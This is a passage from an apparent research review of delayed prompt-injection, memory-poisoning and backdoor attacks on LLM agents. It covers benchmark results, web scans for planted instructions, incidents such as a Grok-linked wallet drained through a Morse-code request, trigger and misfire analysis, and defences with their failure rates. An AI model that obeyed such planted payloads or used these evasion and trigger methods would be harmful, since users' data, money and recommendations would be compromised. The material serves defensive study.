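| Skills: dormant instruction | 27.2% | 1.4% | 28.6% |
| Skills: instruction that asks first | 57.2% | 4.1% | 61.4% |
| Skills: corrupted fact | 91.7% | 1.8% | 93.6% |

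These percentages count only runs with a successful save. A dormant instruction was saved to memory in 86% of all runs. About three-quarters of the saved instructions that had seemed harmless in the first session caused harm in the second. Across both sessions, about 73% of all runs led to harm, compared with the 35% reported for the main test.

One possible reason is that the text used to plant the memory also includes an instruction not to act on it yet. That instruction is in the context during the first session but not the second. Wording may also explain the small gains for instructions in skills. The planted notes describe the task as part of the current session, so an agent that reads them later has a reason to treat them as out of date. An attacker could word them differently. The harm rate for corrupted facts in skills had little room to rise, because nearly all of them had already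 caused harm.

The totals give the chance of harm on at least one of two occasions. They don't give the success rate of a new session by itself, because the researchers didn't repeat the runs that had already succeeded. *Bad Memory* (2026) tests the agent in one session, runs another session and then tests it again, carrying over every change to the agent's state. That design can show whether an attack builds up over time. However, *Bad Memory* places the payload directly in a memory file, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would save the payload.

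Li and colleagues tested only one other model this way, Qwen3.5-Flash. It gained about 30 percentage points for corrupted facts in memory, 10 for dormant instructions in memory and almost nothing for skills.

### Twenty interactions later

With Qwen3.5-Plus, the researchers also added harmless requests between planting a false fact and requesting the action that used it.

| Interactions after planting | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
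|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session history | 62.7% | 48.0% | 46.7% | 41.3% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Memory | 49.3% | 51.3% | 48.0% | 44.7% | 39.7% | 42.7% |
| Skills | 68.5% | 57.1% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 62.2% | 63.1% |

Most of the decline in the session history came early. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution, because the hostile text becomes a smaller part of the conversation as it grows. The figures for memory and skills were steadier. The drop for memory was less than seven points and could be due to chance, since each figure is based on about 150 tests.

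The agent had instructions to review all its memories at the start of every interaction, so it didn't need a search to find the false fact. In a retrieval store like the one in the Oslo example, hundreds of newer records might push the false fact out of the top results. The test also covered only the most successful kind of payload, and 20 interactions is short compared with the 100 sessions in the Trojan Hippo experiments.

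### Real tools and a fixed attack

Li and colleagues repeated part of the study in OpenCode, an existing agent framework, with 150 tasks on each of two models. The agent used OpenCode's own instructions and worked with real web pages, files, a database and a local server, although search results came from a cache. Instructions that ask first succeeded about 14% of the time on Qwen3.5-Plus, judging by the paper's other figures, so that attack can work without invented tool results or the benchmark's own instructions to the agent.

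The replication doesn't show how far the simulation had distorted the rates, because the tasks were different and the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning in OpenCode, whereas the Qwen models had used it in the main test. The payloads were also still fixed. In the main benchmark, the researchers had refined each delayed template for at most three rounds on no more than five cases, checked it on up to five more, and then used it unchanged on every model. This was meant to represent an attacker who widely spreads a message that takes little effort. An attacker who practises on a copy of the target, like the one in the Trojan Hippo tests, might do considerably better. Fixed wording also makes it easier for a defence to look effective, yet neither of the two simple defences that Li and colleagues tried removed the threat.

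## Planted instructions found outside the laboratory

The fixed attacks in *Plant, Persist, Trigger* represent an attacker who spreads one low-effort message as widely as possible. In 2026, several teams searched the open web for messages of this kind and found thousands of pages with instructions addressed to AI systems. Most of the instructions were crude, and website owners had written many of them to keep AI systems away.

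### A search through 1.2 billion pages

The most detailed count is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, April 2026). It covers about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half contains 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

1. They collected phrases typical of injections from papers and industry reports, then varied the wording until they had 3,963 search phrases.
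2. A program searched every page for all of them. It also searched the HTTP headers, technical lines that a server sends along with a page and that browsers don't display. It found 27,860 matches.
3. Two reviewers removed matches in tutorials, news articles and code samples, often judging similar matches as a group. They accepted every match in a header, because such a phrase has little other reason to be there.

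The remaining 12,075 injections were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. Excluding the headers, the reviewers confirmed only about 30% of the matches.

Site operators had written 81% of these injections themselves. Another 18% were in material that others had posted, such as job advertisements, and under 2% were in comments and forum posts. It was therefore uncommon in this sample for a stranger to slip text into someone else's website, as is assumed in many laboratory studies. However, Common Crawl leaves out most social media, where strangers write much of the content.

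Khodayari and co-authors searched Common Crawl for planted instructions. To find more, they also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers.

They searched both sources directly for injection phrases, so the results add examples but don't measure how common injections are. The combined collection has 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. One template, which tells the model to repeat a fixed text endlessly, accounts for 1,018 of those hosts.

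| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it output nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

An injection could have more than one aim. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must appear under both. Many of the "offensive" injections may therefore come from site owners trying to spoil the output of programs that copy their pages. Only 157 injections contained destructive commands, such as deleting a database, and 48 promoted a job candidate.

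About 70% of the injections were in places that browsers never display, and headers alone held about half. Another 2,703 were in the ordinary content of the page but hidden by styling, for example by matching the text to the background colour, placing it behind another element or outside the visible area, or making it tiny. A human visitor could have read only 236 of the injections.

The paper describes injections as long-lived because 66% of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection at that time. But the sample includes only pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so it omits injections that had disappeared before then. Injections look less long-lived when followed forward, since about a third of those in ordinary page content had disappeared by January 2026.

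### Whether models obeyed the specimens

Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 distinct planted instructions on 13 models. They gave each model every page in four forms, from plain text to the raw server response, and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%.

The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed commercial ones. Plain text was the riskiest form, at 3.9% across all models and 8% for small ones. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that its author hid a passage, so the passage looks like any other. The raw response had a rate of only 0.2%, but a quarter of those runs failed, mainly because the input was too long for the model. In six runs, the model recognised the injection but still obeyed it.

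These were models writing summaries, without tools, so the test doesn't show what an agent would have done. Each distinct specimen also counted once, however many pages carried it. With those reservations, the two results together give a rough idea of the background risk:

$$\frac{9{,}676}{1.2 \times 10^9} \times \frac{81}{5{,}200} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-7}.$$

A model that summarised random pages would follow a planted instruction about once in eight million pages, and the instruction would usually be a request for nonsense. Agents instead read what a search returns or what someone sends them, and an attacker can influence both.

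### What security companies and Google found

In March 2026, Unit 42 published 12 cases of planted instructions that it found while monitoring the web. One page advertised "military" glasses at a fake discount and contained 24 injections in various disguises, all meant to make an AI ad checker approve the advertisement. Unit 42 says this is the first such case it has observed, but it knows of no confirmed success against an ad checker in use. Injections on other pages were meant to make an agent buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 through PayPal.

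Unit 42's percentages differ greatly from those of Khodayari and colleagues. Visible text accounted for 37.8% of Unit 42's deliveries, compared with 1.5% of the injections in the academic collection. Data destruction made up 14.2% of the attackers' aims in Unit 42's data, while destructive commands made up about 1% of the academic collection. Unit 42 doesn't give the number of pages behind its percentages or explain how its systems selected them, so its figures can't show how common such pages are. It also grades severity by intent, so a hidden instruction to delete a database counts as "critical" even if no AI that reads it has a database to delete.

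In April 2026, Google reported the results of scanning several editions of Common Crawl for prompt injections. It searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to sort the matches, and finished with human review. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business or deter AI agents, or harmless guidance on how to summarise a page. Google found a small number aimed at stealing data and some aimed at deleting files, mostly from individuals who seemed to be experimenting or joking. It saw little sign of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

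The number of planted instructions in Google's malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without absolute counts, we can't tell whether that was a rise from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

A newer scan by Signals Corps covered 217 million server responses from a 2026 edition of Common Crawl. IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* reports that nearly 8,000 sites sent headers addressed to AI systems. This isn't evidence of a rise from the 285 hosts in the earlier study, because Signals Corps counted every such header, and only some were meant to manipulate the AI systems reading them. One of the most striking examples, a header urging agents to run a command, came from a research project set up to study such attacks.

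Between July and October 2026, Ox Security analysed 542,207 software components that people install for their agents, including skills and MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile text in a tool's description) appeared in 26% of the skills and 22% of the MCP servers that Ox had flagged as suspicious. The article doesn't give the number flagged, so these percentages don't measure how likely a newly installed skill is to be hostile.

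### Buttons that ask an assistant to remember

Companies have also begun to target assistants' memories through commercial websites. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to do this, and named the practice AI recommendation poisoning.

Suppose Dana is reading an article about staff dinners on an event-planning company's website. She clicks a button that opens her assistant with a message already filled in. The message contains a request to summarize the article and an instruction to remember the company as the place to go for event planning. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may recommend the company weeks later, when Dana has forgotten the article.

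This is a sleeper attack if it works, but it isn't quite indirect injection, because the model receives the company's words as a message from Dana. Training a model to trust users more than web pages doesn't protect against this. In the *Hidden in Memory* tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved far more false memories about an agent's actions when the request came from the user than when it came from a document.

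Over 60 days, Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, law, software, marketing and recipes, and one sold security products. All were real businesses, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers among them. Many could have used ready-made tools advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

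Microsoft established what the prompts said and who benefited from them. It also showed, using an invented website, that an assistant could save such an entry. But it doesn't report how many people clicked a real button, how many assistants saved the request, or whether any recommendation changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier, are hypothetical.

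The count also leaves out any button whose link nobody sent by email, and Microsoft doesn't say how many links it examined. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) wrongly gives the figure as more than 50 companies, apparently a mix-up between the prompts and the businesses behind them.

### Presence, obedience and harm

An instruction planted on a page shows that someone tried to influence AI systems, but not whether an agent would obey it, which researchers can test by experiment. For the instruction to cause harm, a real person's agent must read the page, obey the instruction, have the necessary tools and permissions, and cause a loss that nobody prevents or reverses.

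SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a website that Zscaler reported in July 2026. The site offered a fake Python library and used search-engine tricks to attract visitors. It contained hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a small "license fee" in cryptocurrency.

- **Presence.** The page was live, and Zscaler traced its owner to ten code repositories linked to similar sites.
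- **Obedience.** Zscaler gave 26 models a browser and a payment tool in an isolated test. Four of them paid, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- **Harm.** The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but not for the amount that the page requested.

Even a matching payment wouldn't have proved that an agent was fooled, because the page also asked human visitors for money.

Reports up to autumn 2026 document very little confirmed harm to ordinary users. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, says criminals are developing tools for these attacks, which is evidence of intent. Many other stories concern researchers' demonstrations, like those on ChatGPT and Gemini. For example, TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes an attack on the agent Manus that used a flaw that has since been fixed.

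In May 2026, an attacker took about $200,000 in cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot on X, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message*. The attacker first sent the wallet a digital token that widened its permissions, then asked Grok to decode a Morse code message and pass it to Bankrbot, a bot that can move funds. The decoded message was a transfer order, and Bankrbot carried it out.

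The attacker gave Grok the request directly, so this was only partly an indirect injection. From Bankrbot's side, it resembles Hardy's story of the compiler, because a stranger used Grok's authority for their own purpose. The money came from a wallet tied to the chatbot, not from someone who had asked an assistant for help. The source is also weak, an entertainment site that relies partly on another outlet's account.

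Few victims have been confirmed, but that is not strong evidence that few exist. Someone whose assistant recommends the wrong supplier has no reason to suspect that a planted memory is the cause, and a company that discovers a leak may not publish how it happened.

### How the search method shapes the count

Harmless text can inflate a count of injections. Articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases as real attacks, and Google found that most of its initial matches were harmless text of this kind. Unit 42's report opens with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the examples in it. The notice is protective, but a scanner could reasonably flag it because it is a web page instruction addressed to AI systems.

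Adding up separate reports can also count the same payload twice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes a page that the security company Forcepoint found in April 2026, with instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal. A month earlier, Unit 42 had described a payload with the same amount and payment service, and the two may be the same.

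Other features of the method make counts too low. Khodayari and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, because their search could miss injections in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording. A site can also show hostile text only to AI agents and send Common Crawl a clean page. Private emails and shared documents, which carried many of the attacks on real products, are not in the archive.

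The search phrases also affect what kind of attack a study finds. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of their injections tried to replace the model's task outright, but many of the phrases they searched for were commands to do that. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists only four trigger patterns, and two are versions of the command to ignore earlier instructions.

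This selection probably lowers the measured rate of obedience too. Scanners search for the best-known phrases, which developers have had years to train models to resist. The 1.6% in the summarising test therefore applies only to attacks that a keyword search can find. If the restaurant's website gave a false bank account number, the page would contain no suspicious phrase, and a scanner could detect the attack only if it had the correct number to compare.

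## What decides when an attack fires

A false account number on the restaurant's website does no harm until Dana's agent has read the page and she asks it to pay the deposit. EchoLeak needed a question that brought the hostile email into the context. SpAIware needed only a new chat, and AgentPoison needed a phrase the attacker had chosen.

In *ElasticBack*, Sui, Qin and colleagues (2026) propose a general rule for attacks that leave the weights unchanged. They write that "an injection fires only within its interaction" (when the model acts on it), and that dormant payloads are activated by ordinary queries, not by a selective trigger. Their full wording is narrower. It refers to "a selective trigger carried by a shareable artifact" because they are distinguishing earlier attacks from their own, which uses a hostile skill. The broader rule is still worth testing because, if it were true, a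 tester could expose any dormant payload by giving the agent enough ordinary work.

### Text that nothing stores

For a payload to fire in interaction $t$, its text must be in the context, any condition attached to it must hold, and the model must act on it. Let $C_t$, $K_t$ and $O_t$ equal 1 when these things happen and 0 when they don't. Then the payload fires if

$$F_t = C_t \times K_t \times O_t = 1.$$

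An ordinary injection has no condition attached, so $K_t$ is always 1. If the application keeps nothing from the interaction and the agent never reads the source again, $C$ is 0 in every later interaction, so an agent that ignored the text once can't obey it later. The first half of the claim is therefore correct for text like this.

But hostile text often outlasts the context it arrived in. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, hostile input normally ends with the context unless something copies it into memory, configuration, an output or another agent. Outputs are easy to overlook, but if Dana's assistant quotes a hostile sentence in a summary and she saves the summary, the assistant may read that sentence again next month. Conversation history is another exception. One session can hold many interactions, so a payload in the history can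 fire on Dana's fifth request even if the agent has no memory feature. Researchers then call it a sleeper attack, so the first half of the claim holds partly because they give the exceptions a different name.

The source of an attack can also remain after the interaction ends. A hostile web page left online can trigger the attack each time an agent reads it, perhaps months later, and so can a private document. In Leong's experiment, GPT-5.1 could no longer recall its memories, but it found the forged memorandum again and followed it. Clearing the context is therefore not enough, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* also recommends quarantining the email, document or page that carried the text before anyone reopens it.

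### Why a weight backdoor needs a rare trigger

A weight backdoor is in every copy of the altered model, so it could fire in any interaction with any user. Its designer therefore has to keep it silent nearly all the time. If a model answered 10,000 queries a day and the backdoor misfired on 1% of them, it would misfire about 100 times a day, and someone would soon investigate. To misfire only once in 100 days, it would need a misfire rate of one in a million.

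The attacker chose Dana as the victim by sending her the hostile email. The email doesn't need a trigger to stay hidden from other people, because they never receive it. It can fire the first time her assistant reads it, and the attacker then has what they wanted.

The need for a trigger therefore depends more on how many people the payload reaches than on whether it is in the weights. Misfiring could also expose a hostile record in a memory that a whole hospital shares, or a hostile skill with thousands of users.

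Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) show in *Lazare, veni foras* that a backdoor in a model's weights can stay inactive until its trigger appears. They fitted a change to seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model that can operate a command line, using only 23 example runs. The edited model issued the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test runs containing the trigger and in none of those without it. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the success rate was 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393, again with no observed misfires.

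A test with no misfires can't rule out rare ones. A tester needs about 30,000 runs without a misfire to rule out a rate of one in 10,000 at the 95% confidence level. At 10,000 queries a day, that rate would mean about one misfire a day.

A weight backdoor can fire because of something the agent reads, since its trigger can arrive in a tool result as well as in the user's request. The trigger can be an ordinary string, such as a date or the name of a server. Zeng and colleagues point out that it need not contain any instruction, so a filter that looks for injected instructions would find nothing.

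### From any new chat to a chosen phrase

SpAIware had the broadest trigger of the attacks on real products, because any new chat would activate its stored payload.

In many other memory attacks, the planted text comes back when the user makes a request on a similar subject. In GhostWriter, that request can be very common. Torres and colleagues give sending an email and scheduling a meeting as examples.

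Trojan Hippo's trigger is a named subject, such as tax. With a retrieval store, the search is more likely to return the instruction when Dana asks about tax, and the instruction also tells the model to act only when she asks about that subject. With a sliding window, the email is in the context whatever she asks, so only the model checks the subject. Das and colleagues add that an instruction waiting in a retrieval store leaves no trace that the user can inspect.

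The first trigger in the attack on Gemini's memory was even more ordinary, because almost any short reply from the user would work. MINJA is a borderline case because a question about patient A is routine for that patient's doctor, but the attacker chose the patient, and most queries in a large hospital concern someone else.

These attacks largely fit the claim by Sui and colleagues, but AgentPoison, which they cite in the same sentence, is a counterexample because its planted records take effect only when a chosen phrase appears. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen and colleagues call this a backdoor attack even though the model's weights stay the same. Its successor, MemPoison, by Wang and colleagues, is a second counterexample because it also depends on a chosen phrase.

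An independent study, *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested AgentPoison on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. With the trigger present, the attack succeeded in 76–98% of tests on a coding agent and 28–57% on a question-answering agent. On a web-browsing agent, tested with a slightly different set of models, the rate ranged from zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 87% with Gemini 3 Flash. These rates cover only runs that contained the trigger, so they don't show how often the attack fires without it.

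Feng and colleagues define a backdoor as hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a specific trigger appears. They count PoisonedRAG as a backdoor, although its trigger is just the question the attacker wants answered wrongly. Their definition is broad enough to cover both rare and common triggers.

The claim is harder to refute with its original ending. AgentPoison's attacker alters a store that the agent already uses, whereas the attacker in *ElasticBack* publishes a skill for other people to install. MemoryGraft spreads through files that people download, but ordinary tasks activate it. Sui and colleagues may therefore be right that earlier attacks lacked this exact combination. Testers still can't infer from their claim that agent memory is safe, because a payload there can wait for a phrase that ordinary work never produces.

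### Deadlines, moods and places

A trigger doesn't have to be an odd phrase. In an appendix to *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li and colleagues tested whether a dormant instruction in the conversation history could wait for a cue in an otherwise normal request. They compared their usual trigger, the agent's use of a particular tool, with four kinds of cue, using 50 cases of each.

| Trigger | Example of the cue in the later request | Qwen3.5-Plus | Qwen3.5-Flash |
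|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | None | 12% | 12% |
| Time | The user needs the answer before a 5 pm cutoff | 88% | 82% |
| Emotion | The user is a bit stressed | 86% | 76% |
| Place or keyword | The request is for the Austin office's records | 72% | 64% |
| Two cues together | A system refresh and an onboarding checklist | 78% | 72% |

Each rate comes from 50 cases, so chance could explain many of the differences between the cues, but not the gap of at least 52 percentage points between each cue and the tool-use trigger.

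The experiment shows that these cues can accompany a successful attack, but not that the attack is selective. Li and colleagues don't report how often the payloads fired when the cue was absent. The 12% in the first row may not be that rate. They say they kept the planted instruction the same, but if each payload named its own condition, the payload in the first row had a different condition from the others.

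The tests covered only conversation history, where the payload is already in the context. They left out memory and skills because retrieval and reuse largely determine when a payload stored there comes back. A cue about stress might therefore work less well in a retrieval store, since a search for phone numbers may not return a payload about the user's mood.

People often mention deadlines or say they are stressed, so a payload triggered by either of these cues might fire soon. A combination of cues is rarer and harder to find by testing. A tester with a list of 1,000 possible cues could try each one alone in 1,000 requests, but would need 499,500 to try every pair. *Compositional Threat Analysis* lists other possible triggers, including an organisation's circumstances, an agent's permissions, and information that builds up over several turns.

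### How often a selective trigger misfires

Sui and colleagues measured misfires for their own attack, a hostile skill meant to act only when a chosen phrase appeared in the query. The table gives the range across three kinds of harm.

| Model and task | Fired with the phrase | Fired without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 96–98% | 0–2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 96–98% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82–94% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72–76% | 20–24% |
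| GLM-5.2, other tasks with the same skills | 77–83% | 12–16% |

The abstract describes the misfire rate as "near-zero", which fits three of the four models on the tasks the researchers had tuned the skills for. Each rate in the first four rows comes from 50 skills, with one query of each kind per skill. Even with no misfires in 50 queries, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%.

A small misfire rate can outweigh a high success rate if the phrase is rare. Let $q$ be the share of queries that contain the phrase, $s$ the rate at which the payload fires with it, and $f$ the rate without it. The share of all firings that are accidental is

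$$\frac{f(1-q)}{f(1-q) + sq}.$$

Suppose 1% of queries contain the phrase. With $s = 96\%$ and $f = 2\%$, the least favourable result for the attacker on GLM-5.2's original tasks, about two-thirds of the firings would be accidental. With Claude Sonnet 4.6's average rates of $s = 74\%$ and $f = 23\%$, about 97% would be accidental. Each accidental firing would give users a chance to discover the skill.

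The misfires may happen because the model itself has to judge whether the condition holds. When an agent loads a skill, all the skill's instructions enter the context, so $C_t$ is 1 with or without the phrase. In AgentPoison, the search does most of the selecting, because it usually doesn't retrieve the planted records for a query without the phrase. Sui and colleagues also tested skills with a hand-written condition and a common trigger word, and these misfired on 36–84% of queries. They attribute the higher misfire rate on other tasks to having tuned the condition to the original task.

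### A clock as the trigger

Some stored payloads fire without a query. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) studies agents that run continuously under their owner's identity and can use the owner's messages, files and task scheduler. In one scenario, where the owner is Dana, the attack would work as follows.

1. A stranger emails Dana a tip about a daily "health check" for her computer. The email includes a web address that the attacker controls.
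2. The agent's memory system saves a summary of the email, including the address.
3. Days later, Dana asks the agent to set up the health check she got the email about.
4. The agent retrieves the note and creates a scheduled job that contacts the attacker's address.
5. The scheduler runs the job every day, whether or not Dana uses the agent.

An ordinary request retrieves the memory at step 3, as Sui and colleagues' claim predicts. After step 4, however, only the scheduled time determines when the attack fires. Deleting the email and the memory would no longer help Dana, because the scheduler has its own copy of the address.

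Maloyan and Namiot place this scenario in a grid. The rows are the places where a payload can persist, and the columns describe how far its effect is from where it entered. "Outside the agent" means that another program, such as the scheduler, carries out the payload.

| Where the payload persists | Same channel and session | Same channel, later session | Another channel | The owner's contacts | Outside the agent |
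|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Earlier research | Ruled out | – | – | – |
| Long-term memory | Ruled out | Earlier research | Scenario | – | – |
| Skill written by the agent | Ruled out | – | Scenario | – | – |
| Files | Ruled out | – | – | – | Scenario |
| Scheduled job | Ruled out | – | – | – | Scenario |

A dash marks a combination outside the paper's scope. In the file scenario, the agent follows a web guide and adds a hostile line to a settings file. The line runs when the owner next opens a command window, without the agent's involvement.

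The grid shows how wide the range of attacks beyond ordinary injection is, but not how dangerous they are. Maloyan and Namiot checked parts of these scenarios against the source code of one version of OpenClaw and left measuring success rates to later work. Some steps remain untested, such as getting a model to write a hostile skill.

The grid also rules out too much. In the main test by Li and colleagues, payloads that the agent had saved to memory or skills did harm within the same session. Some of that harm may have come from the original text, which was still in the conversation, but an agent can save a record and retrieve it an hour later in the same chat.

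The grid also doesn't record how rare the trigger is, so a memory that fires in every chat can share a cell with one that fires only on a chosen phrase. Maloyan and Namiot instead classify triggers by what reactivates the payload, which can be a request from the owner, the agent's own activity or an outside event such as a timer. Their definition requires that the attacker do nothing between planting the payload and the harm, so it excludes attacks where the attacker plants a record and later types the trigger phrase.

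### Who controls the trigger

The attacker often chooses the condition, while someone else's behaviour satisfies it. The table separates the two where they differ.

| Attack | Where the payload waits | What wakes it | Who controls that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection on a web page | On the page | An agent reads the page | The user, whose task leads there |
| EchoLeak | In the mailbox | A question on a related subject | The user |
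| SpAIware | In ChatGPT's memory | Any new chat | The user, who can hardly avoid it |
| PoisonedRAG | In a document collection | A particular question | The attacker picks the question, and a user asks it |
| GhostWriter, *Hidden in Memory* | In agent memory | A request on a related subject | The user, though the attacker tries to predict the request |
| Trojan Hippo | In conversation history or agent memory | A named subject, such as tax | The attacker picks the subject, and the user raises it |
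| MINJA | In a memory that users share | A question about one patient | The attacker picks the patient, and another user asks |
| Gemini memory attack | In the conversation, then in memory | Almost any reply, then a related question | The user |
| AgentPoison, MemPoison | In a retrieval store or agent memory | A chosen phrase | Whoever can put the phrase into a query |
| *ElasticBack* | In a skill | A chosen phrase, with some misfires | Whoever can put the phrase into a query |
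| Scheduled job | In the scheduler | The clock | The user, who asked for the schedule |
| Weight backdoor | In the model's weights | Usually a chosen string or situation | Whoever can bring it into the context |

The person who satisfies the condition doesn't have to be the one who planted the payload. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that someone else could discover a trigger and use it, so defenders can't rely on it staying secret.

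A rarer trigger makes a payload harder to notice but also less likely to fire before the system discards it. Suppose Dana makes 20 requests a day and her assistant deletes memories after 30 days, the default in Amazon Bedrock. A planted memory then lasts for 600 requests. If her requests are independent, a subject that comes up in 1% of them has a 99.8% chance of appearing in that time, while a phrase that occurs in one request in 10,000 has only about a 6% chance. An attacker who wants to use such a rare trigger must get the phrase into one of her requests or plant the record in a store that many more people use.

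## Where defences check, and what they miss

A defender also has several chances to stop a delayed payload. Suppose a stranger's email to Dana contains a Trojan Hippo instruction, which makes her assistant send the attacker whatever she later says about tax. The software around the assistant could check for the attack when the assistant reads the email, when the system saves something from it, when a later request retrieves the record, and just before the assistant sends Dana's details. The email with the restaurant's false account number could be checked at the same four points, but it contains no instruction to detect.

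### On reading

The easiest defence to add is a warning to the model. Pulipaka and colleagues tested several against their false-memory attack. One was a plain rule in the system instructions against saving memories at the request of outside content, and another was the same kind of rule with wording improved by an automated search. A third, spotlighting, put markers around outside text and added a strict reminder to save nothing from it. The researchers then repeated the search that had produced their attack, this time with access to the defended prompt, to adapt the attack to each defence.

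The plain rule did little for most models. GPT-5.5, for example, still saved 94.6% of the false memories about the assistant's behaviour. The table shows the share saved under the other two defences.

| Model | Optimised rule, original attack | Optimised rule, adapted attack | Marked text, original attack | Marked text, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 69.6% | 84.0% |
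| GPT-5.5 | 1.2% | 15.2% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 6.2% | 64.6% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.4% | 25.2% | 78.8% | 67.4% |

(The paper's text gives 21.8% instead of 25.2% for DeepSeek.) On Kimi, the optimised rule seemed almost as good as the markers until the attack adapted to it. On DeepSeek and GPT-5.4, the markers were weak from the start. A developer therefore has to test a defence on the model it will protect. The adapted attack sometimes did worse than the original, but an attacker with both would use the better one, so developers should plan for the higher figure in each pair.

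With either the plain rule or the optimised one, the models still saved what users directly asked them to save. The weakness on Kimi fits a general finding by Nasr and colleagues (2025), which Maloyan and Namiot cite, that attackers who adapt to a defence often defeat it even if it stops fixed attacks.

A separate model can also scan a document first and cut out any payload. The best scanner Pulipaka and colleagues tested, Gemma 4 26B, scored above 0.96 at locating their payloads.

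AgentSys, built by Wen and colleagues, instead keeps the email out of the main agent's context. A worker agent reads the email in a separate context and returns only values in a fixed format, such as a price. Ordinary code rejects a reply in any other form. Other components check the worker's tool calls and clean up suspicious text. Attacks succeeded in 0.78% of tests on AgentDojo and 4.25% on ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents. With isolation alone, the rate was 2.19%. When not under attack, the agent completed 64.4% of tasks, compared with 63.5% for an undefended agent, so isolation did not measurably reduce its usefulness.

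Those benchmarks test for harm within a task. The false account number would have the right format if the worker returned it, and the main agent could save it until Dana pays the deposit.

### On writing to memory

A write check can be based on where text came from or on what it contains. Das and colleagues tested two rules based on where text came from. One stores only what the user typed, so neither the stranger's email nor the assistant's summary of it reaches memory. The other stops all saving for the rest of a session once the assistant has opened the inbox. Rewording the email won't get an attacker past either rule, because neither depends on the wording.

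The first rule can't protect an explicit list like ChatGPT's, however, because a hostile email could make the assistant call its memory tool.

Defences that check content let the agent save more, but they must recognise a threat to stop it. Li and colleagues compared three defences on four models, in 1,800 tests of delayed attacks. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 31.8% of the time. Extra warnings in the agent's instructions reduced this to 21.4%, and a classifier that marked unsafe tool results as untrusted reduced it to 19.8%. A runtime monitor was the most effective overall, reducing it to 16.4%. The monitor was a small safety model that inspected tool results and blocked memory and skill updates it judged unsafe.

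About half the successful attacks therefore still worked, even though the attack texts were fixed and not adapted to the monitor. The attack success rate with monitoring ranged from 11.3% to 22.2%, and on Qwen3.5-Flash the simpler classifier did better, at 9.8%. A payload in the conversation history gets there without a memory or skill update, so the monitor's only chance to catch it before it takes effect is when it is read. The monitor can also miss a stored record that looks harmless.

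Gao, Xia and colleagues (July 2026) studied the second gap with a benchmark called *MemPoison*, which is separate from Wang and colleagues' attack of the same name. The benchmark has 1,227 cases of three kinds.

- **Single record.** One record contains the whole falsehood, for example that a company's software now runs at a new address, which belongs to the attacker.
- **Split records.** Several records each look plausible and mislead the agent only when it retrieves them together. One might mention that there is a second server, another that it is faster, and a third its address.
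- **Dormant record.** A rule applies only in a certain situation, such as copying the month-end financial report to an outside address.

The researchers ran the cases on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and counted how often the agent's later response matched what the attacker wanted. The table gives average rates.

| Defence | Single record | Split records | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
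| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model judging each write | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Filter for unusual records | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
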